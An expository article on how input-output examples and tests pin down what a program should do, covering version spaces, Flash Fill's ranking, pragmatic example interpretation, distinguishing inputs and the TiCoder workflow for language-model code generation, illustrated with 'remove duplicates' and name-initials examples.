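# Input-output examples and tests as a way to state what a program should do

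## What an example says about a program and what it leaves open

In programming by example, a user gives a computer sample inputs with the outputs they should produce, and the system searches for a program that reproduces those outputs. Programmers have long done something similar with tests, which run a piece of code and compare the result with an expected one. Both techniques became useful in a new way once language models began to write code from requests in ordinary English. Such a request usually fits more than one program, and a few examples that the user supplies or approves can rule some of them out.

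Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, discusses the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates." One reader keeps a single copy of each number, so that [1,2,3,2,4] becomes [1,2,3,4]. Another removes every number that occurs more than once and gets [1,3,4]. According to Lahiri, a language model typically answers with one line of Python, `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))`, which keeps single copies. The original task comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that researchers use to grade code generators. Keeping single copies is a reasonable guess, but it is wrong for this task because the programmer who set it wanted the 2 removed altogether, as Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) explain in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*

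Software in everyday use implements both of these readings and several others. The function `drop_duplicates` in pandas, a Python library for tabular data, can keep the first copy (the default), the last copy, or none. ACL2's *REMOVE-DUPLICATES*, a function that this theorem prover shares with the programming language Common Lisp, keeps the last copy and turns this list into (1 3 2 4). The `unique` function of NumPy, a library for numerical work, returns the distinct values in sorted order. The Unix command `uniq` detects repeated lines only when they are adjacent, as GNU coreutils' *uniq(1)* documents, so it would leave the list unchanged. The same manual page suggests sorting the input first, which amounts to the NumPy behaviour.

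| Reading | Rule | Output for [1,2,3,2,4] | Output for [3,1,3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Keep the first copy of each value, in the original order | [1,2,3,4] | [3,1] |
| B | Drop every value that occurs more than once | [1,3,4] | [1] |
| C | Return the distinct values in sorted order | [1,2,3,4] | [1,3] |
| D | Keep the last copy of each value | [1,3,2,4] | [1,3] |
| E | Collapse repeats only where they are adjacent | [1,2,3,2,4] | [3,1,3] |

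Suppose the user approves [1,2,3,4] as the output for [1,2,3,2,4]. That rules out readings B, D and E. Sorting (C) is still possible, because the first copies in this list are already in ascending order. If the user then approves [3,1] as the output for [3,1,3], that rules out C and leaves only A.

How much an example narrows the possible readings depends on the input and on which reading the user wants. A user who wants D needs only the first list, since no other reading returns [1,3,2,4]. For a user who wants C, [3,1,3] alone does not rule out D. All five readings agree on [1,2,3], so that input rules out none of them. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same ambiguity with the list [1,2,2,3,4,4,5], where dropping all repeated values gives [1,3,5] and keeping first copies gives [1,2,3,4,5]. A, C, D and E all return the same output for this list, because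 it is sorted and its repeats are adjacent. The list [3,1,3,2] gets a different output from each of the five readings.

### The terms

*Intent* is what the user wants the program to do on every input that matters to them, even if they haven't said it or thought of it. An *input-output example* is one input and the output the program should give for it, such as input [3,1,3] and output [3,1]. A *test* is any executable check on a program's behaviour, and an input-output example is the simplest kind.

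Another kind is the postcondition, a condition that every output of the program must meet. For a user who wants reading B, Lahiri offers two: every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. These apply to all lists, while an example covers a single list but fixes its whole output. The postconditions constrain each output only partly. For [1,2,3,2,4], they accept [1,3,4] but also [4,3,1] and [1,1,3,4], because neither condition restricts the order or forbids repeating a number in the result.

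A *candidate program* is one that the system has not ruled out as the program the user meant. The *version space* is the set of all programs in a given language that agree with every example so far, so it depends on the language as well as the examples. Tom Mitchell introduced the idea into machine learning in the early 1980s. In *Towards Bottom-Up Enumeration in miniKanren via Pruning and Memoization*, Kudasov (2026) takes the examples 2 → 4, 3 → 9 and 4 → 16 and a tiny language with one variable x, the constants 0 and 1, addition and multiplication. Both x·x and x·(x·1) fit the examples. They are written differently but behave identically, and Kudasov counts them as equally acceptable.

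In this language, the examples completely determine the program's behaviour. Every expression is equivalent to a polynomial with non-negative integer coefficients. The only such polynomials with the value 4 at x = 2 are 4, x + 2, 2x and x², and of these only x² has the value 9 at x = 3. If subtraction is added to the language, the version space also includes x² + (x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4). This program matches all three examples because the extra term is zero at 2, 3 and 4, but it returns 31 for x = 5, where squaring returns 25.

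Python is a far larger language than either of these. A is the only one of the five listed readings that fits both approved examples, but the Python version space still contains other programs, such as one that returns [1,2,3,4] for the first list, [3,1] for the second and an empty list for everything else. The examples do not exclude this unwanted program, so a system has to exclude it by other means, such as a narrower language or a preference for likelier programs.

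A *distinguishing input* is one on which two or more of the remaining candidates give different outputs. Yang and colleagues use the same idea to define ambiguity. Under their definition, a request is ambiguous for code generation only when it has two plausible interpretations, I and I′, for which F_I(x) ≠ F_I′(x) on some input x, where F_I is the behaviour that goes with interpretation I. Interpretations that produce the same behaviour on every input differ only in wording.

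Language models sometimes write conflicting programs for the same request, and they do so more often when the request is ambiguous. Yang and colleagues took 1,304 programming tasks, had a model rewrite each request into four ambiguous variants, and collected five programs per request from each model they studied. On the tasks from HumanEval, two programs that GPT-4 wrote for the same request produced different test results 14% of the time when the request was clear and 28% of the time when it was ambiguous. For DeepSeek-V3, the rate rose from 7% to 17%. No model in the study is newer than January 2025, and current ones may well produce conflicting programs less often. But part of the problem would remain however much models improved, because the words "remove duplicates" don't specify whether the 2 stays.

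Two candidate programs may differ because the request has two readings or because one program has a bug, so they can disagree even when the request is clear. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's uncertainty, which is measured by the spread of its answers, from a task's ambiguity, which depends only on what the stated requirements allow. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, asking the model whether a request was ambiguous did not help much. The models flagged clear and ambiguous requests alike, and about half of the requests they flagged were clear originals.

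An *oracle* is whoever or whatever supplies the right output for a given input. Here it is usually the user, and Lahiri argues that only the user can judge whether a specification is correct. Kobalczyk and colleagues describe the oracle's role using two sets, where H contains all solutions that satisfy the stated requirements and H* contains the solutions the user would accept. The task is ambiguous when H contains all of H* plus solutions the user would reject. Each question the oracle answers adds a requirement, which shrinks H, ideally toward H*.

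That account assumes an oracle who always answers truthfully. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people sometimes answer wrongly or do not know, but they leave such answers out of the model as noise. A wrong answer can permanently rule out the program the user wants. For example, a user who wants B might glance at [1,2,3,4] and approve it because it looks tidy. That eliminates B, and no later answer can restore it. If the next question is about [3,1,3], the user asks for [1], which neither A nor C returns, and the empty set shows that something went wrong. If the next question is about [5,6], every reading gives the same output and the mistake goes unnoticed.

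### What two approved examples leave open

The user who wants A and has approved both examples correctly could still get either of two versions of A. In Python, the value `True`, which stands for a yes, compares as equal to the number 1. Python's *gh-77753*, a change to the language's documentation, explains that 1, 1.0 and `True` therefore all index the same dictionary entry. The one-line program that Lahiri quotes builds a dictionary, so it merges 1 and `True` and returns [1] for the list [1, True]. A second version of A could remember each value's type along with the value, and would return [1, True].

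The two versions agree on every list of ordinary integers, so the user could approve a thousand examples made of such lists without ruling out either program.

Whether this matters depends on the user. It never will for a list of house numbers. But if the list comes from a data file in which an entry is either a count or a bare "yes", the dictionary version silently loses information. In conversation, asking for "integers" probably rules out [1, True], but Python classes `True` as a kind of integer, and a type annotation that asks for a list of integers lets [1, True] through. In the terms of Kobalczyk and colleagues, both versions belong to H* for the user with the house numbers, so no ambiguity is left between them, but only one belongs to H* for the user with the data file. Nobody can tell which case applies by inspecting the two programs, and the user may never have considered the question.

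An input-output pair also leaves out whatever a program does besides returning a value. The pandas function also has a setting, `inplace`, that determines whether it changes the original data or returns a new copy. Two versions of A could return the same list for every input while one overwrites the list it received. Two versions could also differ only in speed, with one processing a million entries in a moment and the other taking hours. Programmers can write tests for either property, but only if they think of it.

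### Two gaps

Lahiri uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. When there are approved tests, this gap has two parts, one between the user's intent and the tests and another between the tests and the code. These parts correspond to Lahiri's distinction between specification (what the code should do) and verification (checking that the code does it).

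A machine can deal with the gap between tests and code. To check an input-output example, it runs the program and compares the result with the expected output. A postcondition covers all inputs, but running the program checks only the inputs one tries, so closing the gap entirely takes a mathematical proof. Such proofs exist for some software, but they don't narrow the gap between intent and tests. A program proved to always meet Lahiri's two conditions for reading B could still be the one that answers [1,1,3,4].

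Only the user can close the gap between intent and tests, and the user may have approved too few tests, approved a wrong one, or not yet decided what the program should do with an input that later causes trouble. Passing every test shows only that the code agrees with the tests, so a program that drops `True` from a list can pass them all whether or not the user wants that.

### From examples to proposed tests

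In classical programming by example, the user writes the examples and the system searches a small language for a program that fits them. Kudasov names text transformation in spreadsheets as the main application. Its best-known product is Flash Fill, which Microsoft added to Excel in 2013 and which completes a column of text from a few filled cells. If the result is not what the user meant, the user adds an example. In 2021, OpenAI's Codex showed that a language model could write candidate programs in a general-purpose language from English. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022) introduced TiCoder, a workflow in which the model also proposes tests and the system uses the user's verdicts on them to discard and rank the programs. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024)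 describes this as partially formalizing the user's intent. The user's work has changed from writing examples to judging them, and Lahiri expects such checks to become the main way people interact with code they accept without reading.

How far a user can rely on those checks depends on how much a few approved tests narrow the set of programs they might have meant, and on what anyone can claim about the correctness of a program that passes them.

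## How examples shrink the set of possible programs

Each approved example either shrinks the version space or leaves it unchanged, and the order of the examples does not affect which programs remain.

Mitchell's original theory of version spaces covered programs that sort things into classes, such as yes and no. Lau, Wolfman and colleagues were building a text editor that learns commands from demonstrations, so in *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra* (2001) they extended the theory to programs with any kind of output. This made size a problem, because even a modest language can contain far more programs consistent with the examples than a computer could list.

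### Counting the programs by hand

Suppose a user has a column of names and wants the initials in the next column. Next to "Ann Lee" they type "AL". The system works in a very small language, a simplified relative of the one behind Flash Fill. A program builds the output by joining one or more pieces, each either constant text or a stretch of the input between two positions. A position is a gap between characters, or the start or end of the text. The language has four ways to name a position. It can count characters from the left or the right, or it can point to the gap just before or after a capital letter, counting capitals from the left or the right.

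| Piece | Names for its start | Names for its end |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 from the left; 7 from the right; before the 1st capital; before the 2nd-last capital | 1 from the left; 6 from the right; after the 1st capital; after the 2nd-last capital |
| L | 4 from the left; 3 from the right; before the 2nd capital; before the last capital | 5 from the left; 2 from the right; after the 2nd capital; after the last capital |

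Each of the 4 names for the start of A can go with each of the 4 names for its end, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 ways to copy the letter from the input. Printing A as a constant is a 17th way to produce it. There are also 17 ways to produce L, so 17 × 17 = 289 programs build the output from two pieces. No program can copy "AL" in one piece, because the letters are not adjacent in the input, but one more program prints "AL" as a single constant, which brings the total to 290.

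Now the user adds "MG" for "Maria Gomez". The system finds the programs that fit this row and keeps those that also fit the earlier one. This removes all the constants, because A is not M and L is not G, and all the positions counted from the right, because the names differ in length. For the first initial, three descriptions of the start position and three of the end position still work, which leaves 3 × 3 = 9 ways to copy it. The second initial is in a different place in each name, so only the positions based on capitals still work, which leaves 2 × 2 = 4 ways to copy it. The version space has shrunk from 290 programs to 9 × 4 = 36.

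All 36 programs give the same output for any name that begins with a capital and has exactly one other capital, so a whole column of such names would not remove any of them. "Mary Ann Lee" has three capitals, and the programs disagree on it. Fifteen return nothing, because one of their pieces would have to end before it starts. The other 21 return nine different strings, including "MA", "ML" and "MAnn L". If the user approves "ML", four programs remain. They still disagree on "de Souza Lima", returning "SL", "dL", "de SL" and no output.

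### Why so many programs fit in a small graph

The system can represent all 290 programs without listing each one. It can draw the output "AL" as three points, one before the A, one between the letters and one after the L, with an arrow from each point to every later one. Each arrow stores the ways to produce the text it spans. The arrow for A needs nine entries, made up of one constant, four start positions and four end positions. The arrow for L also needs nine, and the arrow for the whole of "AL" needs one. These 19 entries are enough because each program is a route from the first point to the last, with one way of producing the text chosen for each arrow along the route.

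Lau and colleagues built this kind of storage from two main operations in what they called version-space algebra. A *union* collects alternatives, such as "print a constant" and "copy from the input". A *join* combines parts that a program needs together, such as the start and end of a copied stretch. If every choice for one part is compatible with every choice for the other, the join is *independent*, and the computer can store the two lists of choices separately. The number of programs an independent join represents is the product of the numbers of choices for its parts, but Lau and colleagues show that the space it needs is only the sum of the space for its parts, plus a small constant.

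The saving disappears when the parts depend on each other. In a text editor, for instance, a paste command makes no sense unless something has been cut or copied first. In the worst case, the computer has to store every legal combination. A designer can still treat the join as independent, but this lets some illegal programs into the set.

The number of programs is a product and the number of stored entries is a sum, so the gap between them widens quickly as the output gets longer. Suppose the input is 25 words that start with different capitals, and the output is their 25 initials. With 17 ways to produce each letter, 17^25 programs build the output letter by letter, which is more than 10^30. The 25 single-letter arrows hold 9 × 25 = 225 entries in total, and another 300 arrows for longer pieces hold one constant each, so 525 entries are enough to represent the entire set.

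Gulwani's *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (2011) used such a graph in the algorithm that became the basis of Flash Fill. One of his key observations was that a text with n characters has only about n²/2 pieces, although the number of ways to cut it up grows exponentially. For example, 25 letters contain 325 pieces but can be cut up in over 16 million ways. Gulwani, Harris and Singh report in *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples* (2012) that a later version typically represented 10^20 expressions in a structure of 100 to 2,000 symbols. Le, Raza and colleagues mention sets of up to 10^50 programs in *Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017).

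Gulwani's algorithm builds one graph for each example and then intersects them. Each point in the combined graph is a pair of points, one from each original graph, and each arrow keeps only the labels that the corresponding arrows in both originals share. The method is the same as in the hand count, but the language is much richer. A program can describe a position by patterns in the text on either side of it, so a program that extracts 706 from "425-706-7709" might take the second number, or the text between the first hyphen and the last. Loops let a program repeat a step, for example to collect every capital letter in a title.

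The language also has conditionals, which apply different rules to different kinds of input. One of Gulwani's tasks is to find the month in dates written as 01/21/2001, 22.02.2002 and 2003-23-03. When no single rule fits all the examples, the algorithm divides them into groups and looks for a condition that separates the groups. Here the condition is whether the date contains slashes, dots or hyphens. The algorithm tries to keep the number of groups small because, as Gulwani points out, putting every example in its own group would always satisfy them all but would not generalize.

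Conditionals also let the system detect some mistakes in the examples. In one of Gulwani's cases, a user turned "Otis Daniels" into "Otis, D." but typed "Kimberley, J." for "Kimberly Jones". No rule fitted both rows, and the algorithm found no condition to separate them. It set the odd example aside, learned a rule from the rest and suggested "Kimberly, J." to the user. This works only when a mistaken example conflicts with the others. For more general protection, Lau and colleagues proposed giving programs that contradict an example a small probability instead of discarding them, but they left the details to future work.

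### What the language leaves out

The count of 290 depends on the language as much as on the example. If the tiny language could also locate positions by vowels, 926 programs would fit "Ann Lee" → "AL" instead of 290, and 54 would fit the second example as well, instead of 36. The 18 additional programs fit both examples only by coincidence, because the initial of both "Lee" and "Gomez" ends just before the second-last vowel of the full name. Given "Ann Romero", these programs return "ARom" instead of "AR".

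*Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and Gulwani, 2015) explains that a more expressive language can handle more of users' tasks but may require more examples, because more programs fit each example. Speed is another reason to keep the language small. Gulwani left out patterns of the form "this or that" and allowed only a limited kind of repetition so that his algorithm could enumerate the patterns efficiently.

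A restricted language may not contain the intended program. If the user with the column of names had wanted lower-case initials, the tiny language could have fitted the first row only by printing the constant "al". The second row would then have left the version space empty, which at least signals a problem. Gulwani found several tasks that his language could not express. Most of them, such as turning a date into a day of the week, required knowledge of what the text meant.

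The absence of the intended program from the language is harder to notice when another program happens to fit. One of Gulwani's colleagues had a list of web pages with their visitor counts. He wanted to keep the count where the address contained "pictures" and put 0 everywhere else. The language had no ready-made way to look for that word, but the system still filled the column correctly by counting slashes, because all the picture pages in the list, and only those, had six slashes in their addresses. The program would return 0 for a page stored directly in the pictures folder, whose address would have only five.

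A richer language does not always require many more examples, provided that the system has a good way to choose among the programs that fit. Gulwani and colleagues (2012) added table lookups to a language. With one table of month names and another of endings such as "st" and "nd", their system could turn "6-3-2008" into "Jun 3rd, 2008". On more than 50 tasks, it needed at most three examples per task, and one was enough for 70% of the tasks.

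In a general-purpose language such as Python, that choice is unavoidable. If a program P fits the examples, so does a program that returns any output y for an input x that no example covers and otherwise does the same as P. The version space therefore contains a program for every possible output on every uncovered input. Since there are infinitely many choices of x and y, infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples. Two examples left only nine possible answers for "Mary Ann Lee" in the tiny language, but in Python they would leave every possible string.

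Le and colleagues note that even a small language usually contains infinitely many programs, because nothing limits the constants a program may use. Their algorithms therefore search a finite part of the language.

### Ranking the programs that remain

Ranking orders the programs that fit the examples by how likely each one is to be what the user meant. Many systems do this with probabilities. *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) gives the formula as P(prog | D) ∝ 1[prog ⊢ D] · P(prog). The term 1[prog ⊢ D] equals 1 if the program fits the examples D and 0 if it does not. P(prog) is the *prior*, which measures how plausible the program was before the user gave any examples. The formula therefore eliminates programs that don't fit the examples and ranks the rest by their prior.

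Lau and colleagues describe a case where the prior favored the wrong interpretation of an example. A user of their text editor, SMARTedit, wanted to delete the comments from a web page's source code, and demonstrated by moving the cursor to the first comment and deleting it. The word "sample" came before that comment, so the movement fitted several descriptions, including "go to row 4, column 21", "go to just after *ample*" and "go to the next comment marker". SMARTedit ranked the "ample" description highest and moved the cursor to the end of the word "example" in the next paragraph, giving this guess a probability of 36%. The correct position came second, at 26%. The designers had decided from experience that people most often search for strings of about five characters, so the prior favored "ample" over the four-character marker that opens a comment.

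The user rejected the first guess and accepted the second, which counted as a new example. That example eliminated the programs based on "ample" and all those based on fixed rows and columns. At the third comment, SMARTedit gave the right position a probability of 93%.

Gulwani's 2011 system followed Occam's razor by ranking simpler programs higher. Programs ranked higher if they had fewer pieces, copied text from the input instead of using constants, and used patterns instead of fixed character counts. These criteria can conflict. For "Ann Lee" → "AL", the constant "AL" has fewer pieces than a program that copies both initials, so a system that puts fewer pieces first would choose the constant and write "AL" next to every name in the column. Favoring copied text avoids this but can cause other errors. Pu and colleagues describe a system with a penalty for constants that learned from "Richard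 Feynman" → "Mr Feynman". It took the r of "Mr" from "Richard", so it turned "Stephen Wolfram" into "Ms Wolfram".

Singh and Gulwani show that this is hard to fix with a simple rule. In one of their examples, a user wants "Roger" to become "Mr. Roger". Flash Fill's language has over 10^3 ways to get the r in "Mr." from the input and over 10^4 ways to get "Roger", which multiply to more than 10^7 programs that copy the r, all of them wrong. A rule that treats very short pieces as constants would help here, but it would fail for another user who wants "Mark Sipser" to become "M.Sipser", because the M has to come from the input.

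Singh and Gulwani therefore had a computer learn the ranking from past tasks. Each training task came with several examples. They labelled a program correct if it fitted all of them and incorrect if it fitted one but not the rest. Each program received a score, f = w·x, where x is a list of features and w a list of weights. The features included the length of a copied piece, whether its neighbours were constants, and how often its pattern occurred in practice. For each example, the training procedure compared two scores:

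sign(max f over incorrect programs − max f over correct programs)

The loss is +1 if an incorrect program ranks first and −1 if a correct one does. The procedure adjusted the weights to minimize the total loss, using a smooth approximation so that small changes in the weights would change the total. The order of the lower-ranked programs does not matter, since the user sees only the output of the top one. To find the top program, the system searches the graph much as a route planner finds the shortest path, without listing the programs.

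A language model can replace such a ranking. When it writes programs from an English request, it produces some far more often than others, and these frequencies act as a prior. It is unlikely to write a program that returns the right output for the two example lists and an empty list for every other input, even though that program fits the examples. Unlike a ranking over spreadsheet programs, this prior also reflects the wording of the request.

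Relying on a model's prior can leave out the program the user wants, because the model supplies only the few programs it has written, whereas a version-space graph contains every consistent program in its language. Suppose 90% of the programs a model writes for "remove duplicates" keep one copy of each repeated value, and the other 10% drop repeated values entirely. A user who wants repeated values dropped approves [1,3,4] as the output for [1,2,3,2,4], which rules out the more common kind of program. If the system has collected five programs, there is a 0.9^5, or about 59%, chance that all five are of that kind and the example eliminates them all. The system can then add the approved example to the request and have the model write more programs, but the right one may still not be among them.

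All these priors favour what most users want. Someone with an unusual intent has to supply more examples than someone with a common one, even if both describe their tasks equally well.

### Why a few rounds were enough

Gulwani reported that his system typically needed one to four rounds. In each round, the user supplies or corrects some outputs and the system learns again. He tested it on more than 100 tasks from online help forums and Microsoft's Excel team. One round was usually enough if the user began with an example of each format in the data, and most tasks had one to three formats. The most any task needed was four rounds and ten examples.

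The few examples behind these figures may have left more than one program in the version space, because Gulwani counted a task as solved when the output was right on the rows in the spreadsheet. He describes a forum user who wanted to extract phone numbers such as 865-000-0030 from longer strings. The expert who helped eventually proposed a program that looked for three characters, a hyphen, three characters, a hyphen and four characters. A program that accepted only digits, or only numbers starting with 865, might have produced the same column for that spreadsheet.

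Even by this generous standard, elimination alone would not have been enough. In the initials example, 290 programs fit "Ann Lee" → "AL", but only 36 of them also handle "Maria Gomez", so a system that picked one of the 290 at random would get that row right 12% of the time. If the user also wants "ML" for "Mary Ann Lee", only 4 of the 290 (1.4%) are right on all three rows. A system that happens to rank "first capital and last capital" highest would choose a correct program from the same 290 after seeing only the first example.

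Singh and Gulwani measured the effect of ranking by testing Flash Fill's language with two rankings, the hand-written rules from 2011 and the learned one, on about 175 tasks. They trained the learned ranking on some of the tasks and tested it on the rest. It reduced the average number of examples needed from 4.17 to 1.48. In one run with 123 test tasks, the learned ranking produced a correct program from a single example for 91 tasks, and the hand-written rules did so for none. After the first example, the version space was the same under both rankings, so the difference came entirely from the order of the programs in it.

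That result is hard to reconcile with Gulwani's earlier report, which relied on the same kind of hand-written rules. The earlier report counts rounds, each of which can contain several examples, while Singh and Gulwani count individual examples. The two papers also use different sets of tasks. Singh and Gulwani had only five examples per task, and the old rules failed on 72 of the 123 tasks within that limit, so 4.17 probably understates how many examples those rules needed. Neither paper resolves the difference, but both support the view that the number of examples a user has to give depends heavily on the ranking.

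The other rows in the spreadsheet can also help rank the programs. Gulwani and colleagues suggest moving a program down the ranking if it returns nothing for another row, or if its output there looks different from the outputs the user has given. With "Mary Ann Lee" in the column, this would demote 26 of the 36 programs before the user had typed anything in that row. The remaining ten all return two capitals. Four give "MA" and four give "ML", and nothing in the data favours either. *BlinkFill* (Singh, 2016) also uses the structure of the input data to reduce the ambiguity the examples leave.

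A ranking that is usually right can still be wrong without any visible sign, so Le and colleagues call ranking "not a complete solution". A user can check the results in a short column and correct a bad one, but this becomes cumbersome or impossible in a large spreadsheet.

### The choice of example as evidence

The methods described so far treat an example as a fact about the program and ignore why the user chose it. Pu and colleagues argue that the choice is also evidence, because people usually pick examples to be informative, and a system can take this into account. The idea comes from pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how listeners infer more than a speaker's words literally state.

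The model has three steps. A *literal reader* gives equal probability to every program that fits the example. A model of a careful user then chooses among the true examples for their program, and favours those from which the literal reader is likely to recover it. Finally, a *pragmatic reader* works backwards from the example to the program, on the assumption that such a user chose it. In symbols:

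- literal reader: P_L0(prog | D) ∝ 1[prog ⊢ D]
- careful user: P_S1(D | prog) ∝ P_L0(prog | D)
- pragmatic reader: P_L1(prog | D) ∝ P_S1(D | prog)

Three of the readings of "remove duplicates" illustrate this. A keeps the first copy of each value, C returns the distinct values in sorted order, and D keeps the last copy. Suppose the user may show only one of the three examples in this table.

| Example | Literal reader | Chance that a careful user picks it | Pragmatic reader |
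|---|---|---|---|
| [3,1,3] → [1,3] | C 1/2, D 1/2 | C 1/2, D 1 | C 1/3, D 2/3 |
| [1,2,3,2,4] → [1,2,3,4] | A 1/2, C 1/2 | A 1/3, C 1/2 | A 2/5, C 3/5 |
| [3,1,3] → [3,1] | A 1 | A 2/3 | A 1 |

A user who wants A can give either of two true examples. The literal reader recovers A with certainty from [3,1] and with probability 1/2 from [1,2,3,4], so the careful user picks them in the ratio 2 to 1, or with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. A user who wants C also has two examples, but they are equally informative, so the user picks each with probability 1/2. If the system receives [1,2,3,4], the literal reader considers A and C equally likely. The pragmatic reader compares the probability that a user would give this example for A (1/3) and for C (1/2), and gives C a probability of 3/5, because someone who wanted A would probably have shown [3,1].

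The answer depends on which examples the system assumes the user could have chosen. If the user could also have chosen a fourth example, [1,2,3,2,4] → [1,3,2,4], which only D fits, a user who wants D would choose it two times out of three. When the system receives [3,1,3] → [1,3] instead, the programs and the example received are the same as before, but the probability of D drops from 2/3 to 2/5 and C becomes the most likely program.

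Pu and colleagues work through a game in which the programs are the ten possible line segments on a row of four cells. The user points out that the two middle cells are filled. Four segments fit this example, and the literal reader gives each a probability of 1/4. The pragmatic reader gives 0.31 to the segment that covers just those two cells, and between 0.19 and 0.28 to each of the longer ones. This small shift ranks the natural interpretation first without a hand-written preference for short segments.

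They also built a larger system for patterns on a 7 × 7 grid and compared the pragmatic reader with one that used a hand-written prior. When their model of a careful user supplied the examples, the pragmatic reader needed 3.34 examples on average and the reader with the hand-written prior needed 3.8. This test favours the pragmatic reader, which was designed for a user who behaves exactly as the simulated one did. They also report that the pragmatic reader did better than the literal reader with human users.

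The method takes a lot of computation, because the system has to consider which other examples the user could have given and which programs each would fit. The grid language had 17,976 distinct programs and 343 possible single-cell examples, few enough for a computer to list. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm cannot yet handle languages like Python, where such a list is impossible.

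A more basic objection is that real users may not choose their examples so carefully. Someone filling in a spreadsheet often starts with the first row simply because it comes first. Gulwani concluded from the help forums that users "cannot be expected to provide representative inputs in the first round". When the position in the spreadsheet determines the example, the choice gives no information about the program, so the literal reader is the right one. A user who wants A and happens to have [1,2,3,2,4] in the first row would get sorted lists from the pragmatic reader.

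A system can allow for this by assuming a mixture of users. Suppose half of them choose carefully and the other half pick one of the two lists at random. After [1,2,3,2,4] → [1,2,3,4], the probability of C falls from 60% to about 55%. C is still more likely than A, but an ordinary prior favoring A can easily reverse that. If users want A twice as often as C, the probability of A is 57% even when every user chooses carefully. Pu and colleagues expect that people will learn what a pragmatic system assumes and adapt their examples to it, which would help regular users more than someone who uses the system once to fill in a single column.

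## How a system chooses which test to show the user

A system can choose an input on which the remaining programs disagree and prompt the user for the right output. Because the system picks the input, it does not have to infer why the user chose an example.

### Asking until no two programs differ

Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010), in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, built a system around such distinguishing inputs. One of its uses was working out what malicious software does. Malware writers often scramble their code, but an analyst can still run a fragment and see its output. The system uses the scrambled fragment as the oracle and tries to write a short, readable program that behaves the same way.

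Seshia, one of the paper's four authors, describes the procedure in *Sciduction* (2012). The system starts with one or more random inputs and gets the oracle's outputs for them. It then repeats three steps:

1. Find a program that fits all the examples so far.
2. Look for a second program that also fits, together with an input on which the two programs give different outputs.
3. If there is such an input, ask the oracle for the right output, add the new example and go back to step 1. If there is none, stop and return the program.

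An SMT solver carries out the first two steps. It searches for values that make a logical formula true, or proves that none exist. Here those values are the programs and the input. Each answer from the oracle eliminates at least one of the two programs, since they cannot both be right.

One of the scrambled fragments multiplies a number by 45 using a loop and several switches that obscure what it does. In less than half a second, the system found an equivalent program with four short steps. The program multiplies the number by 4 and adds the original, which gives 5 times the number. It then multiplies that result by 8 and adds the result once more, which gives 45 times the number.

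When no distinguishing input exists, all the programs that still fit behave identically on every input, so the system can return any of them. The result is correct even on inputs that nobody asked about, provided the language contains a correct program. In this system, programs are loop-free combinations of components from a fixed library. According to *Sciduction*, if no combination matches the target, the system may report that nothing fits or return a wrong program that fits every example.

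The guarantee also requires every answer to be right. That is easy when the oracle is running code, but *Sciduction* notes that the oracle could also be a human user.

In some languages the procedure would never stop. In the arithmetic language with subtraction, squaring was not the only program that fitted 2 → 4, 3 → 9 and 4 → 16. Asking about 5 eliminates x² + (x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4), but x² + (x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)(x − 5) fits all four examples and differs from squaring at 6. Adding another factor always produces another program that fits, however many outputs the user supplies. Limiting program length would solve this, because the language would then contain only finitely many programs.

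### How TiCoder picks a test

Finding a distinguishing input with a solver requires a precise logical model of the programming language. Lahiri and colleagues point out that mainstream languages lack a reasoning engine that could do this. TiCoder therefore has a language model write tests as well as programs, and runs them to see where the programs differ. The procedure has these steps:

1. The user describes a function in English and gives its name and parameters.
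2. The language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests. To get the tests, TiCoder gives the model an unfinished check to complete, along with the function, whose body is either empty or one of the candidate programs. It can also make variants of the tests.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every program and records which ones pass.
4. It ranks the tests and shows the user the top one.
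5. The user answers "pass", "fail" or "undefined". "Pass" removes every program that does not return the proposed output, and "fail" removes every program that does. "Undefined" removes nothing.
6. TiCoder repeats steps 4 and 5 until it reaches a set number of questions or has no tests left. It returns the approved tests and the remaining programs, ranked by how many of the generated tests they pass.

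"Undefined" is for tests that have no right answer. Lahiri and colleagues give the example of a square-root function that should accept only non-negative numbers. Testing it on −4 does not help identify which program the user wants. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* adds that users must be able to skip a test they are unsure about, because one wrong verdict removes every correct program.

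A rejected test can be as useful as an approved one. In an example from Lahiri, a user asks for a function that finds "the shared elements from two lists". The user rejects a test whose expected output keeps duplicates, so TiCoder discards the programs that keep them.

TiCoder prefers tests that split the remaining programs evenly. If G+ is the set of programs that pass a test and G− the set that fail it, the score is

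min(|G+|, |G−|) / max(|G+|, |G−|)

An even split scores 1, and the user's verdict then removes half of these programs either way. If all the programs pass or all fail, the score is 0.

The table applies this to five programs, one for each reading of "remove duplicates". A keeps the first copy of each value, B drops repeated values entirely, C sorts the distinct values, D keeps the last copy, and E collapses only adjacent repeats. The last two columns give the average information in the user's answer when all five are equally likely. One bit is the information in an answer that halves the number of equally likely candidates. If a share p of the candidates would lead to an answer, that answer contributes −p log₂ p to the average.

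| Proposed test | Programs that pass | Score | Bits from a yes or no | Bits from stating the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1,2,3,2,4] gives [1,2,3,4] | A, C | 2/3 | 0.97 | 1.92 |
| [3,1,3] gives [3,1] | A | 1/4 | 0.72 | 1.92 |
| [3,1,3] gives [1,3] | C, D | 2/3 | 0.97 | 1.92 |
| [3,1,3,2] gives [3,1,2] | A | 1/4 | 0.72 | 2.32 |
| [1,2,3] gives [1,2,3] | All five | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third tests use the same list, but the third scores higher because two programs return its proposed output. So the value of a yes-or-no question depends on both the input and the output the model proposes.

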